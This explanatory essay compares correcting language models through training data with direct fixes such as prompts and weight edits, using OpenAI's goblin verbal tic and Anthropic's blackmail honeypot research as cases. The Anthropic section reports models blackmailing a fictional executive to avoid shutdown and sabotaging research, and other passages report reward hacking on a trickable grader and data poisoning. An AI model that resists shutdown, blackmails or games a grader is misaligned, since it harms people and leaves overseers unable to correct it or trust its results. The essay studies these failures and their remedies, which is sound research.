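# Changing an AI model by changing its training data, and what outsiders can check

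## Training data, and the two ways to correct a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The developer collects a very large set of examples instead of writing rules for the model's behaviour. A training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the network predicts those examples well. Much of the finished model's ability and many of its faults come from the examples.

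A developer who dislikes something a model does can either change the training data and train again, or change the finished model or the software around it. The second kind of correction, called a direct fix, leaves the training data unchanged. Examples include placing an instruction in front of every conversation and changing a handful of weights by hand. The choice affects how much effort a correction takes and how far its effects spread. It also affects how much outsiders can learn about the correction, because few developers publish their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, notes that developers often let the public download a model's weights but rarely release the data and decisions behind them.

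### The stages of training

Developers train models in stages, each with its own kind of data. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The model with 32 billion weights trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar text. Midtraining followed, on a mix of 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and question-answering, and then a short stage on long documents. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining that has a smaller dataset than the former and a larger one than the latter.

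What comes after is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually has three parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with the responses the model should give. In the OLMo 2 recipe that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reproduces, only the tokens of the response count towards the training objective.
- Preference tuning uses preference data: two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better.
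- Reinforcement learning (RL) uses prompts and a means of scoring. The model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The "data" here is partly the grader.

The order of training stages can vary. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers ran RL first, on five copies of the model, each for a different kind of work. They then merged the copies by combining their weights, and did supervised fine-tuning last. Their pretraining data also included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which is text written by a model, so a flaw in such data may have come from another model.

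Some stages of training cost much more than others. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which comes to 2.75 million dollars at two dollars per processor-hour. Ettinger and colleagues report that roughly 47 of those days went to pretraining and the two stages after it, and 9 to post-training. Supervised fine-tuning took about two days, including trials of four settings. A developer who traces a fault to the pretraining corpus would have to pay most of the total again to retrain the model, and so has a strong reason to try a fix in post-training first.

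### Five operations on a dataset

Data curation means deciding what goes into a training set. It determines the dataset's composition, which is what the set contains and in what proportions after the developer has removed, added or rewritten material. Most curation consists of five operations.

- **Filter:** drop whatever fails a test. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, kept mainly English text and removed pages that matched a blocklist, as *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) recounts.
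- **Reweight:** change how often the model sees each kind of text. The Olmo 3 team repeated documents that scored high on quality.
- **Select:** choose a limited subset to train on. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an AI agent picks 10,000 examples from a set of 665,000.
- **Rewrite:** keep a document's content and change its wording or form. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes mixing model-written versions of web text one to one with ordinary web text.
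- **Add:** put in examples that were not there. When tests of the merged *K2-Horizon* model showed trouble with unfamiliar software formats, the team added demonstrations that covered the gap.

In practice, developers combine these methods. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a typical pipeline for synthetic data removes near-duplicates, discards incoherent text, checks the format, and keeps only what a judge model scores highly. Rewriting can also save text that a filter would discard. *DataOrchestra* (2026) points out that simple rules cannot repair a broken table or formula, but a language model often can.

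Outsiders can check additions to training data much more easily than removals. Anyone with access to the dataset can search for an added document and read it, but they can find a removed document only if the developer also publishes the collection it came from. The Olmo 3 release includes both a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it, so anyone with enough storage can compare them. However, neither contains what the team discarded while cleaning the pool.

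### The correction loop

Correcting a model through its data is a cycle in which the developer sees a bad output, guesses what caused it, changes the data, retrains the model, and tests it again. Retraining usually continues from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, rather than starting from scratch.

Models that reason at length sometimes fall into "doom loops", for example, repeating a stretch of text until they hit their output limit. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a remedy used on a family of Arabic-centred models. The developers concluded that each repetition makes the next more likely, so they targeted the token that starts the loop. They collected the models' own looping outputs and built preference data from them, with the token that started the loop as the rejected choice and other tokens that the model had ranked as plausible at that point as the chosen ones. They then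 trained the models briefly on these pairs, with a constraint that kept the models' other predictions close to what they had been. The small *K2-Horizon* models went through a similar stage.

That fault was easy to diagnose because it appears at an exact place in the output. Most faults don't, so developers have to guess the cause, and this is the weakest step in the loop. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues planted a fault to test how well deletion works. They corrupted 1% of an image classifier's training images by whitening a few pixels in one corner and giving the images a false label, so the classifier learned to mislabel any picture with the white patch. They then simulated a developer who finds some of the corrupted images, deletes them and retrains from scratch. Finding 80% of them was not enough to remove the fault. One method that weakens selected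 weights in the finished model did remove it with only 10% of the corrupted images identified, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy and failed completely on a different kind of corruption. Training data attribution, a group of methods that estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour, aims to replace guesses about the cause with a calculation.

### Why changing the data is indirect

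Suppose the diagnosis is right. The developer still controls only the examples, and the model may generalise from them in ways that nobody specified.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible. They mentioned no parties or politicians, and the dataset passed OpenAI's moderation screening. The model then moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. On prompts that probe for hard-right views, the original model's answers averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 (no extreme content) to 1, and the right-leaning model's averaged 0.28. A model trained on 100 friendly answers about music that showed a preference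 for country reached 0.65.

More surprisingly, the model in the study with the right-leaning economics training also became more extreme on the *left-wing* prompts, from 0.11 to 0.31. So "it became more conservative" doesn't fully describe what it learned. Its score on a standard arithmetic test stayed within a percentage point of the original model's, so that test would not have revealed the change.

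The same study also tested prompting. Putting five of the training examples into the unmodified model's instructions shifted its views in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by much less.

The best-known case of such spread is emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. It turns out to be partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. If $p_{in}$ is the rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject and $p_{out}$ the rate on another, the results fall close to a line:

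$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{out}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{in})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how far the behaviour spreads. If the trained rate rises from 50% to 84% and the rate elsewhere starts at 10% (invented figures), the rate elsewhere ends at about 26% with a slope of 0.63 and about 18% with a slope of 0.37.

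Those two slopes come from the study's models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions. The steeper slope is for models in which only the first three layers could change, and the shallower one is for models in which only the last three could. Adjusting ordinary settings, such as the learning rate or the length of training, barely changed the slope and reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned from the training data. The line is also less accurate for a model left out of the fit, particularly for unsafe advice, so a developer would still have to test a new model.

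The same examples can also have different effects on two models that were trained differently beforehand. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), fine-tuning on one task broadened the effect of later training on a different task.

### Direct fixes

The easiest direct fix is to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. An output filter is a separate program that checks a finished response and can block or replace it. A weight edit changes selected numbers inside the network. Unlearning changes a trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.

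None of these affects only the behavior it is meant to correct. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes using ten test questions at a time to improve a coding agent's written guidance. The changes altered the agent's performance on a much larger set of unrelated problems, and the benefit collapsed when a different model used the guidance.

With unlearning, it is harder to prove that the deleted data no longer affects the model. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) compares unlearning with retraining from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining guarantees that the deleted examples had no influence on the new model. Unlearning estimates their influence, subtracts it, and often adds random noise to cover errors in the estimate. It can therefore offer at best a probabilistic guarantee, and the noise reduces accuracy. Besides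 being expensive, retraining can change the model in unrelated ways, enough to break products that depend on it. The Deep Ignorance experiment tests one version of this choice, whether to leave dangerous text out of pretraining or suppress the knowledge later.

### Snow into road

An image classifier that has mostly seen vehicles on roads may learn to rely on the road, and then do badly when snow covers it. The usual remedy is to collect photographs of vehicles in snow and train on them. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) call this a "very indirect way" to specify behaviour, and try to change the rule directly.

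They started from one photograph of a police van on a road and pasted a snow texture over the road. The two versions show how the network represents the same area as road and as snow. One layer of the network can be treated as a lookup table that receives one vector, the key, and returns another, the value. The edit changes the layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$ so that the key for snow, $k$, returns approximately the value for road, $v$, or $W'k \approx v$. The later layers then process snow as if it were road.

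To protect everything else, the researchers allowed only changes of the form $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}d)^{\top}$. The vector $d$ is the main direction of the snow keys, $C$ summarises the other keys that reach the layer, and $\Lambda$ is the part the procedure adjusts. Inputs that resemble snow get a large correction, and most others get a small one. A single edit took just over a minute.

The test used real photographs of seven kinds of object on snowy roads, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters but not police vans, with about 20 pictures of most kinds. The edit improved recognition across several classes, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same doctored picture did not help. It also slightly lowered accuracy on 246 standard test images that contain snow, from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. The edit would be a mistake for any class that a classifier can recognise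 only by the snow.

The comparison is a little unfair, though, because fine-tuning used only one synthetic picture. The researchers kept their real snow photographs for testing. They showed that an edit works better than fine-tuning when there is only one example, but they didn't test whether it would beat fine-tuning on a few thousand real photographs of snowy roads.

### The same contest in language models

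Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They tried three remedies for the repetition fault in language models.

One was a decoding setting that penalises tokens the model has already used. A high setting reduced loops but also damaged text that needs repetition. One of Google's Gemma 4 models began using made-up commands in computer code because the penalty had made the correct ones less likely.

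The others were a weight edit and new preference data like that in *Jais 3*. Switching off three of that same Gemma model's 430,080 neurons cut loops from 18 to 2 in 96 test outputs. Training on 2,080 preference pairs left the count at 18. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, training worked better than the edit. Editing 100 neurons reduced loops from 181 to 104 in 400 outputs, and training on 20,000 pairs reduced them to zero.

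Training on data may work better than the other method when there is enough data, but the experiment changed the model and the number of pairs together, so it cannot separate their effects. A longer run on the same 20,000 pairs brought some loops back and sharply lowered six of seven scores for general ability. The successful training left no detected loops, but this did not mean that the fault was gone, because 113 of the 181 outputs that had looped before still ran to the length limit without repeating themselves in a way the detector could recognise.

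### The two families side by side

| | Changing the data | Direct fix |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The examples, and through training a large share of the weights | A prompt, a filter, a decoding setting or chosen weights |
| Cost | A short run for a few hundred examples; about 47 days to repeat the stages before post-training for Olmo 3's larger model | Almost nothing for a prompt; about a minute for the snow edit, once the method exists; more for unlearning |
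| Breadth of effect | Can reach subjects that appear nowhere in the new examples | A prompt works only while it is in place; an edit works wherever the network meets the concept, wanted or not |
| Reversibility | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain | Delete the prompt or filter; restore the saved weights |
| Trace for an outsider | A difference between two published datasets, if the developer publishes them; otherwise new behaviour and the developer's word | The prompt, if it is public or leaks; a difference between two weight files, if anyone can download them; otherwise new behaviour |

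The last row needs some explanation. An outsider who has both versions of an open model can subtract one set of weights from the other. After an edit like the snow one, the difference is confined to a single layer. After retraining, it usually spreads through the network, so the outsider can tell that the model changed but not which examples changed it. Developers can also lose track of what happened to their own data. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *CuratorKIT* that curation tools tend to handle each step separately, which makes it hard to work out why a particular example was rejected. Their software keeps a permanent record for every example, but outsiders benefit only if the developer shares it.

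In practice, companies use both kinds of correction at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, the others can still work. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the cause of a change harder to identify from outside. If a chatbot stops doing something, its users cannot easily tell whether the developer retrained it or added a sentence to its prompt.

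Any claim that a developer corrected a model by changing its training data therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the change fixed the fault without causing new ones. The second is who, besides the developer, could tell that the data had been changed.

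## OpenAI's goblins: removing a verbal habit from the data

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. It used them in metaphors, even when the answer had nothing to do with folklore. OpenAI eventually traced much of the habit to a score it used in reinforcement learning. It then changed the score and the training data, and instructed one model to stop mentioning goblins. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI's own account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

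### Tracing the habit

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very alarmed, because the level still seemed low. Developers usually learn that something has gone wrong when a test score falls, but none had fallen.

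GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time the goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Its system prompt described a playful, wise mentor and included an instruction for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

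An internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. But the Nerdy prompt alone could have explained the pattern, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins. To find out whether training was involved, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during RL. For each task, Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

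Comparing answers to the same task was a good design, because it rules out the possibility that some subjects lead to both more goblins and higher scores. The 76.2% measures how consistent the preference was, but not how large. A reward unaffected by creatures would favour them in roughly half the datasets by chance. The reward may also have favoured playful answers in general, which tended to include goblins, though the effect on the model would be much the same.

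### The feedback loop

Suppose a model writes several correct answers to a question about a memory leak, and one of them calls the leak a goblin. The personality reward gives that answer a slightly higher score for style. The score applies to the whole answer, so training makes all of it more likely, including the word "goblin". In the next round, more answers contain goblins, so more can receive the higher score.

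Ordinary reinforcement becomes a feedback loop when the developer reuses the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. In RL, goblins appeared by accident and happened to score well, but fine-tuning on those answers trains the model to reproduce the goblins directly. The fine-tuned model then produces more goblins, some of which may end up in the next set of examples. Preference data can carry the habit in the same way.

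The evidence for the reward's role, which the audit covers, is better than the evidence for the recycling. OpenAI reports that it found "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but gives no number. It doesn't describe training a model without those examples to see how much of the habit remained. The loop is plausible, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the recycling added to the habit.

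### Why it reached people who never chose Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was running under the Nerdy prompt. Users who never touched the personality menu got goblins anyway.

One reason is that every personality runs on the same weights, so training under one prompt can also change the model's behaviour under the others. OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate tripled from 1% to 3% under Nerdy, a rate of 0.01% elsewhere would have risen to about 0.03%. So the habit could spread everywhere and still be overwhelmingly concentrated in Nerdy.

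The model may also learn the Nerdy style as part of how it normally writes if answers in that style are reused in a general fine-tuning set.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, an experiment partly inspired by the goblins, gives some idea of when a habit like this stays limited to the prompt used in training. The researchers trained small open models under a fixed system prompt to use the word "Goblin" in answers to varied questions, then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, a role much like Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

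That seems to contradict what happened at OpenAI, but another result from the experiment may explain the difference. The researchers first gave a model goblin training with no system prompt, then trained it further under various system prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Once the default assistant had the habit, the effects of later training under a special personality were no longer confined to that personality. OpenAI's models may have had a similar history, because each generation could inherit creature-filled examples from the one before.

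The comparison is loose because the researchers taught the word by direct demonstration, whereas OpenAI's models learned it through a reward. The same paper also tests RL, on a coding task whose grader could be tricked. After training under a "programmer" prompt, a model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. So a behaviour learned through RL under one prompt can also appear under another, and an instruction may not be enough to stop it.

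### Four remedies

OpenAI tried to remove the goblins in four ways, two of them in training and two outside it.

| Remedy | What it changed | Where it applied | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring Nerdy, March 2026 | A system prompt that users could choose | ChatGPT | The missing option, and a drop in creature words on OpenAI's chart for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward | The scoring of answers in RL | Future models | OpenAI's statement |
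| Filtering the data | The training examples | Future models | OpenAI's statement |
| Adding an instruction | The prompt in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | The full text, and a command for removing it |

Retiring the Nerdy personality quickly reduced mentions of goblins, because so many came from that personality, but left the model's weights unchanged. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option and still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, because it had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

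OpenAI needed both training fixes. If it had removed only the reward, models would have kept learning the word from the old examples. Filtering the examples but keeping the reward would have let the next round of RL produce new goblins, which could then have been collected as training data. Neither fix could help GPT-5.5 without redoing work already under way. When employees began testing that model in Codex and immediately noticed the goblins, OpenAI added a line to the prompt.

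*The Persona Hierarchy Model* tested adding data instead of removing it, which might have let OpenAI keep Nerdy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the goblin examples along with ordinary answers, with no system prompt, that the model had written before the goblin training. Its goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 62.7%. The method needs a starting model without the habit, but by the time OpenAI understood the problem, its recent models were already mentioning goblins in ordinary answers.

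### The trouble with frogs

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for goblins, it found other creatures. It classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words too. "Frog" was also common, but most uses of it were legitimate.

A word list alone cannot distinguish a verbal tic from a relevant use of the same word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs at that point. By that definition, "pigeon" is probably a tic in an answer about tax law but not in one about city birds. A filter that deletes every example containing "pigeon" removes both. If OpenAI had put "frog" on such a list without checking, it would have removed mostly good examples along with a few bad ones.

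It is unclear how carefully OpenAI filtered its training data. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered data "containing creature-words", which sounds like a word list. In a post on X the next day, it described filtering data in which creatures appeared "in irrelevant contexts", which would require a person or a model to judge each example. A word list is easy to apply but also removes good examples. Judging each example would keep those, but the results depend on the judge, and a model that overuses goblins itself may count them as relevant too often. OpenAI hasn't said how many examples it removed, or whether it filtered pretraining data as well as fine-tuning data.

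### What people outside OpenAI could see

The public learned about the prompt before it learned what had caused the habit. OpenAI had posted Codex's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub as part of making the program open source, as Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* explains. An X user called arb8020 pointed out a strange line in them, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless clearly relevant to the user's request. The ban appeared twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words and was absent from the prompts for earlier models, according to an Ars Technica report carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive*. Anyone could see what the fix was and which model it was for.

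Finding the reason was much harder. For *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an outsider spent about an hour trying to reproduce the habit. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author concluded that the evidence counted against training rewards as the cause and slightly favoured the idea that coding personalities brought out the habit. OpenAI later attributed the habit to a training reward.

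The tests were reasonable for an hour's work, but direct questions about creatures don't measure the habit, which was using goblins as metaphors in unrelated conversations. Ten attempts are also too few to catch something uncommon. LM Arena, a site that collects people's comparisons of models, did find evidence of the goblins in its much larger traffic. One commenter on the LessWrong post had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and then saw goblins in every other turn of a conversation. Others had the complete text of the fix but still could not work out what it was fixing. They supposed that a tester had misunderstood "gremlin", an old engineering word for a mysterious fault, or that a model had written the list of creatures itself.

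In the same experiment, when asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten with no system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the prompt for Codex, a coding tool. That prompt contains thousands of words besides the ban, so something else in it may have caused the reversal.

OpenAI published its account the day after Willison's post. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that public discussion of the prompt led OpenAI to explain. If so, people know about the data filter only because someone spotted the instruction. OpenAI also supplied a command that removes the lines about goblins before starting Codex, so users can compare results with and without the instruction, but they can't do the same with the filter.

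Ordinary documentation would not have revealed it either. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, which describes the model and its safety testing, mentions filtering data for quality, personal information and harmful content. The card for *GPT-5.6* describes "diverse datasets" that include public information from the internet. Both descriptions are too general to show whether OpenAI also filtered out mentions of pigeons.

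### Whether the filter worked

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It was the first major release after the goblin account, so it was the first that might have benefited from the new data. OpenAI does not appear to have published a count of creature words for it or for later models such as GPT-6 Astra. The only drop in creature words that OpenAI has reported came after it retired Nerdy, a step that changed no training data.

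An outsider could check whether a newer model still has the habit by collecting many thousands of its ordinary answers, with any instruction against creatures removed, and comparing them with answers from GPT-5.5. If the habit had disappeared, the cause could be the filter, the missing reward, or any other change OpenAI made between the two models. Only OpenAI could separate these causes, because doing so would require training a model with the reward removed and the creature-filled examples left in.

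## Anthropic's blackmail tests: writing new data against a failure

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic concluded that the cause was a lack of certain examples in its training data, so it had a harder fault to look for than OpenAI, which could search its data for goblins. Researchers have searched the data of the OLMo models for examples responsible for a fault, but Anthropic wrote new data, trained on it and measured the result, many times over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in unusual detail, including the attempts that failed.

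### The test

In the best-known scenario, an AI system has access to the email of an invented company called Summit Bridge. It learns from the messages that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The testers have also given the AI a goal in its prompt, such as serving American interests, which it can't pursue after a shutdown. They then see whether it threatens to reveal the affair.

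Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, so the problem was not unique to Anthropic's training.

Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because it deliberately gives the model a chance to misbehave. They call the failure agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action by a model that is working as an agent, with tools, rather than just talking to someone. The 96% rate was measured under extreme and artificial pressure, and Anthropic says it has not seen the behaviour in real use. Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

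### What Anthropic thought had gone wrong

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Training for other skills, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers concluded that the failure came from a gap in the safety training data. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not for a model that reads email and acts on it. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go.

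Some support for this comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. The safety training seems to have attached good behaviour to a character called Claude more than to AI systems in general. Anthropic also found evidence by running a scaled-down version of post-training on a small model. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter Anthropic post about the same research, reports that the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have gone up.

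The case against the second cause, a side effect of training for other skills, is weaker. The RL runs that Kutasov and colleagues describe used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they can't show whether RL on coding had made the model worse.

Anthropic made a stronger claim in a tweet, blaming the behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that the research has little to do with this claim. ("Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence.) Anthropic showed that new data can fix the fault, which doesn't show that old stories caused it. The objection seems right, because adding stories about good AI could help whatever the original cause was. A direct test would train one model on a corpus with the evil-AI stories and another on the same corpus without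 them, and neither post describes such a test.

### Refusing was not enough

The table gives the main results. "Three honeypots" means the average of tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| New training data | Size | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30M tokens | Three honeypots | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30M | Three honeypots | 22% | About 3% |
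| More of the same | About 85M | Three honeypots | 22% | About 1% |
| "Difficult advice" chats | 3M | Three honeypots | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with many positive stories | Not given | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, which start from the finished Claude Sonnet 4. Its starting rate is higher because it counts only blackmail and because the model had received little chat training.

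Anthropic first trained the model on scenarios very close to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal in the system prompt and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers ran the model on these scenarios, used a judge model to discard transcripts in which it misbehaved, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the rest. The misalignment rate still fell only to 15%.

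Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing examples with the preference model, which scores responses during RL, but this worked even worse. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at identifying good behaviour in these settings.

The next version kept the same kind of scenario but changed how the AI explained itself. When generating the responses, the researchers tried adding different paragraphs to the system prompt. The best one described an AI that opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to humans. They deleted the paragraph before training, so the model learned to answer that way without the instruction. The rate fell to about 3%, and then to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

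The two kinds of transcript look fairly similar. In one generated without the paragraph, an AI that assesses damaged ships could sabotage a faster but less careful competitor, but it weighs safety against delay and declines. In one generated with the paragraph, an AI whose performance is unfairly compared with another system's notes that altering the figures would be falsification, and plans to object through the proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but the second spends much more of its answer on its obligations.

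The number of examples did not explain the improvement. The researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, repeated some measurements, and got similar results.

One variant of the training data placed good responses after an instruction to "stop at nothing" in pursuit of the model's goals. On its own, that instruction makes Claude behave worse. Training on these examples reduced misalignment more than training on good responses without the instruction, presumably because the model learned to resist a bad prompt.

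### Advice about someone else's dilemma

All these examples resembled the test, which made the improvement hard to trust. So the researchers wrote a dataset they called "difficult advice", in which the user, rather than the AI, has the ethical problem. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the AI gives advice.

One example, which they picked at random, involves a security architect for a power grid. Company rules require human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of network capacity. Attackers now move faster than the approvals, and the architect asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to name a number. It asks why an automated response in 2019 cut off 47,000 customers, then suggests letting easily reversed measures run automatically while people approve the riskier ones. Unlike the blackmail tests,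 the conversation involves no threat to shut down an AI and gives the model no email to misuse.

Three million tokens of these chats did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on them. The researchers produced the set in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should think and behave, into sections.
2. Have Claude invent situations in which a user wants help with a hard and moderately high-stakes problem.
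3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by removing background that a real user would never bother to give.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response.

To see which steps mattered, the researchers left some out and trained again. Without the fourth, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full version's rate. Almost all the benefit came from the sixth step, rewriting the responses. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely better than the original model's 22%.

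This is surprising, because the unrevised responses were already on the right subject and Claude had written them with a helpful instruction. In the scenarios that resembled the test, adding an instruction had cut the rate to 3%. Perhaps data that is less like the test has to be better written to have the same effect. But the advice set was also about a tenth of the size, which may explain some of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues think the revised answers work because they teach ethical reasoning. The experiment is consistent with that view but doesn't show which feature of the revised answers made the difference.

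Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all this, and it was also the model that the data corrected. The researchers preferred it to the larger Opus 4, which was more prone to blackmail. So Sonnet 4 could recognise and write much better answers when given the constitution, even though it misbehaved in 22% of the tests. OpenAI's goblins probably spread in part because the company reused its models' answers as training examples. Anthropic also reused its model's answers, but only after a review against a written standard.

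Training on the advice also changed what the model wrote in the Summit Bridge test. In a typical answer before the training, it acknowledged that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that the stakes justified it. In one answer afterwards, it listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. These explanations are part of the visible response, and the datasets contained no hidden reasoning.

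### Documents and stories

If the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, another remedy was to change what it fell back on. Anthropic did this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on synthetic text that resembles pretraining data. Most of the documents described an AI that acts according to Claude's constitution, whereas chat examples show a model how to answer.

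For variety, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then split each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress, and wrote several documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude revised every document, and a final round of scoring removed the weak ones. Under its instructions, Claude had to write in a range of tones, some critical of the constitution. It could not invent facts about the world, which the model might have learned as true, or use overused names such as Chen and Sarah.

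A set of documents totaling more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on positive stories cut the rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens, though the smaller sets also differed slightly in content.

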